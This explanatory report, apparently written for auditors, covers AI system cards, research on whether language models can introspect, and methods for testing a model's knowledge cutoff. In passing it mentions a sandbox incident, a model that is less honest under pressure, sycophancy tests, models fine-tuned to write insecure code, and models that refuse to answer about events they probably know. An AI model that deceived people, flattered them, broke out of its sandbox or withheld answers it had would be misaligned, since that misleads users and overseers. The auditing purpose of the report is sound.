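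Readers cannot check some omissions. After another Claude model had reviewed a draft of the card, Anthropic disclosed that it could not describe two more observations by outside partners without third-party approval. It considered both less concerning than the sandbox incident, which may be right, but readers cannot verify that judgment.

Changes to the tests can also make a decline hard to notice. In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and expanded the categories of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. Anthropic stopped reporting some older models' results on Gray Swan's test because attackers had targeted those models in the competitions that supplied the attacks, which made the comparison unfair. These reasons are sensible, but each change means that readers can no longer follow the same set of results from one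 card to the next.

Developers also publish unfavourable results about their own models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5 on its overall measure of misaligned behaviour, and less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. One of OpenAI's seven points is that Astra's reasoning is less useful than Sol's for catching misbehaviour. Such statements don't win either company customers, so they deserve more trust than a claimed improvement of the same size. They also show that neither company discards all its unwelcome results.

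Published regressions are a reason to believe the card's figures, but not to assume that the card is complete, because a company could report five small regressions and leave out a large one. Results from testers who can publish without the developer's approval are better evidence of whether the card is complete.

### Transparency scores and legal duties

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) provides one outside check on the completeness of developers' documentation. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the previous year. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, because the index team had added indicators and raised the standard for several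 others. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, reports in its own article titled *Transparency in AI is on the decline* that these two companies share no information about their models' risks or how they reduce them, and concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

The index has limited use for judging a particular card. It covers Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all much older than the models discussed here. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports for scoring, while the index team prepared Anthropic's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also discloses a possible conflict of interest. Klyman joined Google in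 October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and took no further part. Above all, the index measures disclosure, not accuracy, so a company could earn a point for publishing a figure that later turned out to be wrong.

The law sets some minimum requirements for this documentation. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the rules it has to meet. The California act, as passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, a category that depends on how much computing was used in training. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The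 state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban on false statements probably wouldn't cover a wrong score on an ordinary test of coding or honesty.

The European rules mostly cover documents that the public doesn't see. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give it to regulators on request, and supply more limited information to companies that build on their models. The code of practice provides a standard form for the technical documentation. The Act allows a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A regulator may therefore have a fuller account of a model than its published card, with a clearer penalty for errors.

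Buyers can use the same requirements as a checklist. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for choosing language models in the German public sector, includes a table for comparing models' documentation with what the code requires. *MÖVE* argues that inadequate documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model.

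## What a model's statement about itself can rest on

A reader can judge a model's statement about itself by finding out where it came from, just as they can judge a figure in a system card by finding out how the developer measured it. The statement may come from a fact learned in training, the text of the conversation, a guess based on general knowledge of AI, or introspection. Only introspection would make the model a better source on itself than an outsider who had read the same material.

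### What counts as introspection

A model introspects only if it has privileged access to its internal states, meaning access that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks. Those states are its activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the model can access the fact it reports because its internal states encode that fact.

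Many true statements that a model makes about itself are not introspective by this definition. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which it probably learned from fine-tuning or read in its prompt. The paper's other example, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication", is less clear. It might be introspective, unless the model's training included a lot of negative feedback on multiplication, in which case another model could draw the same conclusion from the same data.

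Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements for introspective awareness. First, the model's report about its internal state must be accurate. Second, the report must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developer trained it to meets the first requirement but not the second. Third, the state must influence the report inside the model, without the model having to read its own output. A model that notices it has been tricked into breaking its rules by rereading its own strange replies is using evidence the user can read too. Fourth, the model must register the state before putting it into words. If a researcher stimulates the concept of love and the model answers "I am thinking about love", the stimulation may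 only have made the model more likely to say the word.

Guesses from general knowledge are the hardest to rule out because they are often right. For example, almost any chatbot can correctly answer yes when asked whether it sometimes invents references, even if it has no information about itself in particular.

### The dispute over sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. The programmer sets it, and the model cannot read it directly. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model can still introspect on it in a minimal sense, which requires only that the model's report is accurate and that a causal process connects it to the internal state. They do not require private access, partly because some philosophers believe that people, too, work out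 their own states much as they work out other people's.

Comșa and Shanahan show that even this thin definition excludes some reports. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants, then said that its creative process included having "read the poem aloud several times". The model had no way to read aloud, so the description was almost certainly an imitation of human writers. In their view, a model's report of its temperature can meet the definition, because temperature changes the text the model produces, and the model can use that text to judge whether the setting is high or low.

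In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person correctly reports a fever, the report is accurate and depends on their body's state, but few people would call it introspection. For introspection, Song and colleagues require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

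Researchers asked four OpenAI and Google models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, almost regardless of the real setting, which the researchers varied from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models that were shown the same prompt and sentence.

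However, neither the models reporting on themselves nor outsiders could infer the temperature from one sentence better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that the models were judging style, but it does not show that an outsider can match a model that reports its temperature accurately. Most of these reports would also fail the thin definition, since it too requires accuracy. Song and colleagues' definition is still more useful to an auditor, who has no reason to prefer a model's account of itself if another model could do equally well from the same text.

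### Predicting and describing its own behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on examples of its own behaviour. They then gave it new prompts and asked about the answer it would give, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the option that made more money. Llama had to reply without reasoning in writing first. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If Llama's predictions relied only on the examples, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did.

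On sets of tasks that neither had trained on, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, while Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

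The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of another model's answers. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had memorised a description of itself, it should have kept describing the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property in question. This would also explain why models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of a reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Perhaps they could not work out that much text before answering. Before the special training, models were equally poor at predicting most of their short answers, so the result is weak evidence about an ordinary product.

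The sycophancy test, in which models predicted whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", is especially relevant to auditors. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, given the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Llama therefore had no advantage over an outsider in predicting a weakness that users care about.

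Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama's advantage might come partly from those differences and not from introspection. A fairer comparison would use an outside model almost identical to the one it was predicting. Their tests of 21 open models included versions of one model that its developer had trained from different random starting points.

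"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested models on language because their knowledge of it can be measured directly. A model gives every sentence a probability, and of two nearly identical sentences it should give the grammatical one the higher probability. The study compared these probabilities with the models' answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model introspected, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a near-identical copy's probabilities, but they did not. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models differed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result for news, Wikipedia text, nonsense sentences and random strings of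 words.

The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood the questions. They seem to have answered them using a different kind of knowledge from what they use to produce sentences. This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, who had trained their models for the task. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not, and they acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently.

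Some self-reports concern a lasting tendency rather than a single answer. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code would describe its code as insecure. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the pretraining data may already have linked insecure code with statements about writing dangerous code. In that case, the model could have made the connection without observing anything about itself.

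*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a study in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. Each person had random preferences over five features, and the training data included the choices but not the preferences. When asked how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their actual choices. Before fine-tuning, the models' guesses were almost unrelated to those weights, so the answers could not have come from common sense.

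Fine-tuning may have stored a description of the models' preferences, and the models may later have recalled that description like any other fact. A user would hardly care, as long as the description was accurate. More importantly, anyone who can sample enough of a model's choices can estimate the same preference weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues knew the right answers. An auditor can therefore usually check a model's description of a lasting tendency against its behaviour.

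### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested introspection by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

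A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition prevented the model from finding the concept by reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with injections at the most effective strength and position in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect anything. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

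In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on something internal.

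These results are better evidence of privileged access than the temperature case, but Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The ability also depended on the experiment being explained to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which is closer to what a user might ask, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injection. Even successful answers often included details that Lindsey could not verify and suspects the model made up, such as what the thought felt like.

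### Which conclusions survived 2026

Lindsey required the model both to detect an injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested these separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Their experiment was much larger, with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable answers, depending on where in the network they injected the concept, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama showed the same gap. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

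Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their wrong answers should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and then fill in a likely word. The models name some concepts correctly because the injection itself makes them more likely to say the matching word.

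Even the detections need some caution, because they may partly reflect a bias towards answering yes. At many positions in the network, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one position where its reports about itself seemed more specific, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported an injected thought more often than that, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

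Singh and colleagues require second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the model must represent something about its own processing, such as that its normal state has been altered. They contrast this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. The rule could detect injections very reliably without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

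Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept instead of injecting one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections too. At first, the only other option was to report that nothing had happened, but the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as an option. This suggests that the models react to anything unusual. The researchers could not run the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations, so the result weakens Lindsey's interpretation but doesn't refute it.

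The same paper re-examines tests in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' activations. Ji-An and colleagues had shown a model sentences with such labels and found that it could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well when trained only on the input words, before any processing by the network. They also scrambled the moral labels used to produce one set of activation measurements, so that the measurements no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

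They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they would hold a known fact against a false claim in the prompt. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. In one comparison it scored 57%, against 48% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Neither test, as originally run, is evidence of privileged access.

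Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations, but their models were free to write different sentences, and writing a more moral sentence naturally produces more "moral" activity. Aoki and colleagues ruled this out by making four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and had to try to raise that score without knowing what it measured. In the plotted example, the measured activity drifted upwards whether the score rewarded upward movement, rewarded downward movement or was random. Some settings showed a statistically significant effect, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The experiment tested control of internal states, which may be harder than reporting them.

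Several of the earlier conclusions still hold in a narrower form. Binder and colleagues' result still shows that training can give a model an advantage in predicting its own short answers, and Singh and colleagues accept that this involves privileged access. Lindsey's experiments still show that some models can detect a disturbance not visible in the text, but the evidence that they recognise what the disturbance is or monitor their own thinking is much weaker. The temperature reports and the label tests no longer count as evidence of privileged access.

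Injection is also artificial. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found some overlap between the parts of a model used to report injected signals and those used to report naturally occurring ones, but only after fine-tuning. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

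### Single states and rates across conversations

All these experiments concern something that could affect the model while it answers, such as an injected concept or a tendency stored in its weights. Much of what users ask about can't affect the model in this way. The training cutoff date, for example, is a fact about a collection of documents. A model can infer a date from the latest events it recalls, but an outsider can make the same inference by questioning it. A failure rate is even harder for the model to know, because it covers thousands of conversations the model can't see, including many that haven't happened yet.

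Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict themselves could estimate one kind of rate fairly well, the probability of giving a particular short reply to a known prompt. For example, a model asked to name an animal might say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, and these probabilities exist while the model produces a single answer. In one test, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training a model on another model's answers reduced the error only to 21.3. To estimate how often it invents a source, a model would also need to know what users ask and which of its answers are wrong.

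| What the user asks about | Could it be present during one answer? | What the answer usually rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Something unusual in the model's processing | Yes | Possibly introspection, often a guess |
| Its likely reply to a given short prompt | Yes | Possibly introspection, or knowledge of how models reply |
| A lasting tendency, such as taking risks | The tendency may be, but not how often it shows | Training, or general knowledge of AI |
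| Its name or version | Only as text or a trained fact | The system prompt or training |
| Its training data cutoff | Only as text or a trained fact | The system prompt, training, or inference from events it knows |
| How often it fails across many users | No | Published results, or general knowledge of AI |

Even a state that is present may change when someone asks about it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built probes, simple measures of internal activity, for four states they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. In 100 ten-turn conversations per model, they asked the model at each turn to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, and compared the rating with the probe's readings before and after the question.

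Where ratings and probe readings were clearly related, readings taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and readings taken after it explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating changed the probe reading a lot, but asking about the length of the previous reply changed it just as much. The ratings also changed little when the researchers asked how the user felt instead. Altering the measured activity usually shifted the ratings in the expected direction, so the models did use it to some extent. But a rating mostly reflected the model's state after it had read the question, rather than the earlier state the user wanted to know about. Larger models were no better in this respect, though the study did not include any as large as the leading commercial ones.

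### How to ask

The wording of a question can reverse a model's description of itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports the answers of OLMo 2, a small open model, to several versions of one question, each asked 25 times. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the model denied it 23 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times. When asked for a one-word answer, with no hint about which to choose, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with activities such as walking by a river and jogging in a park.

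Šekrst also traced where the usual denial comes from. The phrase "as an AI language model" was absent from one large pretraining collection and occurred less than once per billion tokens in another. In the example dialogues used for later training, it occurred more than 2,000 times per billion. The denial therefore came mostly from what developers had taught, and Šekrst argues that it is no better evidence than the claims of consciousness. A model this small is probably easier to sway on consciousness than a large one is on its cutoff. Still, a user who had asked only once, in any of these wordings, would have seen no sign of the problem.

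An auditor can guard against this with a fixed procedure:

1. Open a fresh conversation for every question, with memory and web search switched off. Otherwise the model may repeat something the user said earlier, or read the developer's documentation aloud as if it were self-knowledge. Martorell and Bianchi likewise removed each rating question before continuing the conversation.

2. Ask each question many times at the product's normal temperature, and record every answer. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers will be nearly identical and reveal little. Even if 25 answers agree, a different one could still turn up about one time in nine (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

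3. Use several wordings. These should include an open question, a request for a short answer, and two versions that lean in opposite directions, such as "Your knowledge is up to date, isn't it?" and "Your knowledge is out of date, isn't it?" If the model agrees with both, its answers are following the question.

4. Ask with and without the system prompt. A programmer can do this through the API, though the platform may still add text of its own, as it did for GPT-5.4. If the model gives a date only when the prompt contains it, the prompt is the source. If it gives the same date either way, it probably learned the date in training. An ordinary app user cannot remove the prompt and may have only a published copy to go by.

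5. Add a generic-subject control by asking the same question about AI assistants in general. If a model says that it sometimes invents sources and gives the same answer about assistants in general, the statement may be true but adds nothing about this model. The control is worth the trouble because, in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), answers about assistants in general predicted models' behaviour slightly better than their self-reports did.

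6. Give the question and any relevant transcript to a different model. If it describes the first model equally well, the first model's answer probably didn't require privileged access.

The auditor should report how many times the model gave each kind of answer under each condition, not just the most common answer. If the answers change with the wording, they cannot all be right, and the auditor needs other evidence to choose between them. If they stay the same, the model may have access to the fact, or its developer may have trained it thoroughly to give that answer.

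## Comparing knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is easier to check than most facts about it, because events have dates and a user can ask about them. But people use the word "cutoff" for several dates, which can be more than a year apart for the same model:

- The training data cutoff is the date of the latest material that the developer used in training.
- The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge extensive and dependable.
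- An effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that the model knows a particular subject or source. A model may have one effective cutoff for football results and an earlier one for tax law.
- The system prompt date is whatever cutoff the developer or operator has written there.

If a model with search switched off can name the winners of many matches played after its stated training data cutoff, the stated date is wrong, because results that unpredictable must have been in the training data. A failure to name them is much weaker evidence of when its training data ended, since models also forget or never learn about events from well before the cutoff.

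### What the developers publish

Of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff from the reliable knowledge cutoff, and it does so for only some of its models.

| Model | Training data cutoff | Reliable knowledge cutoff | "Knowledge cutoff", not defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | January 2025 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | January 2025 | – |
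| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 30 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |

The dates for the two Sonnet models come from the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic (2026) summarises each model's documentation. Anthropic considers Sonnet 4.5's knowledge reliable only up to six months before its training data ended.

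The Fable 5.1 system card gives a single date, June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page for programmers, lists June 2026 as both the training data cutoff and the reliable knowledge cutoff. The model probably knows the last month of its training data less well than the previous winter, so it is safer to treat June 2026 as an outer limit until someone has tested it.

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the company's four latest models, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the two separate cutoffs, but the hub's 2 October edition has no cutoff entry for any of these models.

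For some older models, Anthropic's pages give different dates. According to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the data for Sonnet 4.6 ran until August 2025 and the data for Haiku 4.5 until July 2025. The hub gives May 2025 for Sonnet 4.6 and February 2025 for Haiku 4.5, and uses these dates for both the knowledge cutoff and the public internet data. The pages could both be right if Anthropic's other training data, such as work by paid contractors, was more recent than its web data, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic has also changed a date after release. In an earlier version of the hub, it described the knowledge of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as reliable up to March 2025, but the current version gives March 2025 only as their training data cutoff.

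OpenAI publishes one date per model. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026 without defining the term. An exact day looks more like the end of data collection than a judgement about reliability, but that is only a guess.

Google also gives one main date, but qualifies it for one recent model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives the cutoff as March 2026, with a warning that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This is more useful than a single date, although Google doesn't list the domains, so users have to find them by testing.

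Google's documents on Gemini 3 Pro could confuse a reader in two ways. *Gemini models* lists "Latest update November 2025" directly above "Knowledge cutoff January 2025", but only the second date concerns what the model knows. In a public summary of the model's training data, Google (2026) had to give the date it last collected data, and it entered the knowledge cutoff, January 2025. Google may have stopped collecting data that month, or it may have entered a reliable knowledge cutoff in a field meant for a training data cutoff.

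### Why models misstate their cutoffs

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so when a developer finishes collecting data, the web contains much less about the last few months than it eventually will. A model that estimates its cutoff from the events its training data covers most will usually give a date that is too early.

Models also learn from text about older models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) compared the cutoffs that 35 models gave for themselves with those their developers had declared. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, gave September 2021. That is the correct cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and much online text about ChatGPT repeats it. The smaller gpt-oss-20b and OpenChat 3.5, an open model from another developer, gave the same date.

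Both causes would lead a model to give too early a date, and the results are consistent with that. Among the 22 models with a single declared date, 16 gave an earlier date than their developer, 6 gave the same month and none gave a later one. Four of the six that matched were Meta's Llama models, which suggests that Meta had trained them to give the date or put it in their default prompt.

The system prompt can correct such errors, but it may omit the date or contain the wrong one. In *Discrepancy in training data "training cut-off"*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-4o mini gave its cutoff as October 2021, while the website offering the model listed October 2023. According to one reply, the user was reaching the model through DuckDuckGo, which was responsible for putting the date in the system message.

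### The three dates for GPT-5.4

The platform's system prompt for GPT-5.4 did give a cutoff date, June 2024, but it was wrong. OpenAI's reference page lists 31 August 2025, and a second forum user got news up to June 2025 from the model without web search. A later reply in dmarkin's thread cited the documented date and confirmed that the model still gave the wrong one.

The answer "June 2024" shows only what the prompt contained, not that OpenAI was running an older model. dmarkin got the same answer from the general name "gpt-5.4" and from the dated snapshot of 5 March 2026, the only one OpenAI lists. Another user in the thread suspected that system prompts are not necessarily tied to particular models, in which case the date may be left over from an earlier model.

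If the news was accurate and the model could not have guessed it, the training data must have extended to at least June 2025, which rules out a cutoff of June 2024. The evidence is fairly weak because the user did not post the questions or the answers. It also doesn't show that the model's knowledge ended in June, because the user may not have asked about the July events that the model knew.

OpenAI's own date, 31 August 2025, is the only one of the three that could be where the data ends. It is compatible with the user's experience, since a model will have seen relatively little about the last two months before its cutoff. An auditor should record 31 August as the documented cutoff and treat the model's knowledge of that summer as untested.

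The wrong date still matters to users because it made GPT-5.4 hold back on fourteen months of events, at least some of which it probably knew about. The same prompt could also spoil a test of the model's knowledge by causing a sudden rise in refusals at a date unrelated to its training.

### Measuring a cutoff with old versions of documents

*Dated Data* (2024), by Cheng, Marone and colleagues, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. The researchers collected dated versions of the same documents, gave each version to a model, and recorded the model's perplexity. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains this method. Ai2 is the research institute that develops OLMo, one of the models in the 2024 study.

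Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, a researcher takes the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and takes the exponential of the result. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has a low perplexity.

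Suppose an encyclopedia article has a saved version for every month. If the model's perplexity is about 8 for all the versions up to mid-2022 and then climbs to 9 and 10 for later ones, its effective cutoff for that article is around mid-2022. Comparing versions of one article is fairer than comparing different articles, because most of the text stays the same between versions.

In many cases, the effective cutoff was much earlier than the one the developer had declared. This is partly because a new web crawl collects whatever is online at the time, including pages that nobody has updated for years and old copies of pages that have since changed. Developers try to remove repeated text (deduplication), but near-copies can slip through, and it is hard to tell which version of a document has survived. A 2023 crawl may therefore contain one current version of an article and many copies from 2019,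 and the model will learn mostly from the old ones.

The researchers could check this explanation for OLMo by looking up which versions were in its training data, which Ai2 publishes. They also applied the method to some closed models, but could not verify those results in the same way. The method requires the probabilities a model gives to each token, which an ordinary user of a chat app cannot see.

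### Measuring a cutoff with questions about the news

Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, developed a test that needs only the model's answers. They started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a DeepSeek model to turn a selection of them into about 8,400 questions. They then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, whose answers nobody could have known before the event. They rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which a model can answer without seeing any news from that year.

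Each model had to answer briefly or reply "I don't know". The DeepSeek model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. Two people also scored the answers to 500 of the questions, and their agreement with DeepSeek was 0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To find the cutoff, the researchers ordered the scores by date and used the PELT algorithm to look for sudden changes in the average. PELT divides the timeline into stretches and adds up how much the scores vary within each one. Every extra break reduces this variation a little, so PELT also adds a fixed penalty for each break and chooses the division with the lowest total. The researchers therefore did not have to choose the number of breaks for each model in advance.

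PELT found at least one break in 34 of the 35 models. The exception, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored too low in every period for a drop to show. The average score for xAI's Grok-4 was 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff xAI had declared, and fell in two steps around the end of the year. Grok-4's own answer was late 2023. For gpt-oss-120b, the break came in September 2023, ten months before the date the paper lists as OpenAI's declared cutoff. For GPT-4o, the declared date, the model's own answer and the break all fell in October 2023.

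Overall, developers' dates were closer to the measured ones than the models' own answers were. Of the 22 models with a single declared cutoff, 12 had a declared date within three months of their last break, while only 8 gave a date that close themselves. The models' worst errors were also larger than the developers'. The date gpt-oss-120b gave was two years too early even by the measured date.

Claude Sonnet 4 had breaks in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. The second break is closer to the reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025 in Anthropic's current hub than to the March date in the hub's earlier version. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first break may mark the end of the first round of pretraining, after which Anthropic added newer material more selectively.

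However, 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, had a break in that same month. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a round of training at the same time. A better explanation is something the models had in common, such as a change in the web data available to all of them or harder questions after that date. The questions cannot have become harder for every model, though, because Grok-4 and GPT-4o had no break in early 2023. An auditor should test other models on the same questions before attributing a small drop in one model's score to its training.

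Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. After its second break, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95.1% of the questions, so its low score could partly reflect training to decline questions about recent events. After its break, gpt-oss-120b declined only 32.2% and answered most of the rest wrongly, so a user would notice Sonnet 4's cutoff much sooner.

Lucky guesses and grading mistakes also produce some correct-looking answers to questions about events after a cutoff. One model that the researchers examined in detail got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events it could not have known. The questions all come from British and American news outlets, about a third of them from the *Independent*, so the break in a model's score marks its effective cutoff for news in English. It is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of Polish politics or new versions of a programming library.

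### Running a cutoff test

An auditor can run a smaller version of this test on the subject that matters to them:

1. Collect the same number of questions for each month, covering at least six months on either side of the documented cutoff. The answers should be short, easy to check and impossible to predict. Include some months after the model's release, to see how often it is right by guessing.

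2. Use a fresh conversation for each question, with search and memory off, as when asking for a self-report. Check the log or the interface to make sure the model isn't searching anyway, note any date in a visible system prompt, and allow the model to say that it doesn't know.

3. Count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each month.

4. Repeat the questions that the model declined, this time asking for its best guess. If many of the guesses are right, the model has the knowledge and something else is stopping it from answering.

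The following numbers are invented for an imaginary model with a documented cutoff of 31 August 2025, tested with 40 questions per month.

| Month of the event | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 31 | 5 | 4 |
| March 2025 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| April 2025 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| May 2025 | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| June 2025 | 21 | 8 | 11 |
| July 2025 | 12 | 9 | 19 |
| August 2025 | 5 | 7 | 28 |
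| September 2025 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| October 2025 | 1 | 7 | 32 |

From February to May, the model gets about 76% of the questions right. Accuracy then falls to 53% in June, 30% in July and 13% in August, before levelling off at about 4%, which is probably guesswork. If the auditor decided beforehand to set the cutoff at the last month in which accuracy was at least half its earlier level, the effective cutoff is June. An algorithm that fits a single break to the data would also place it between June and July.

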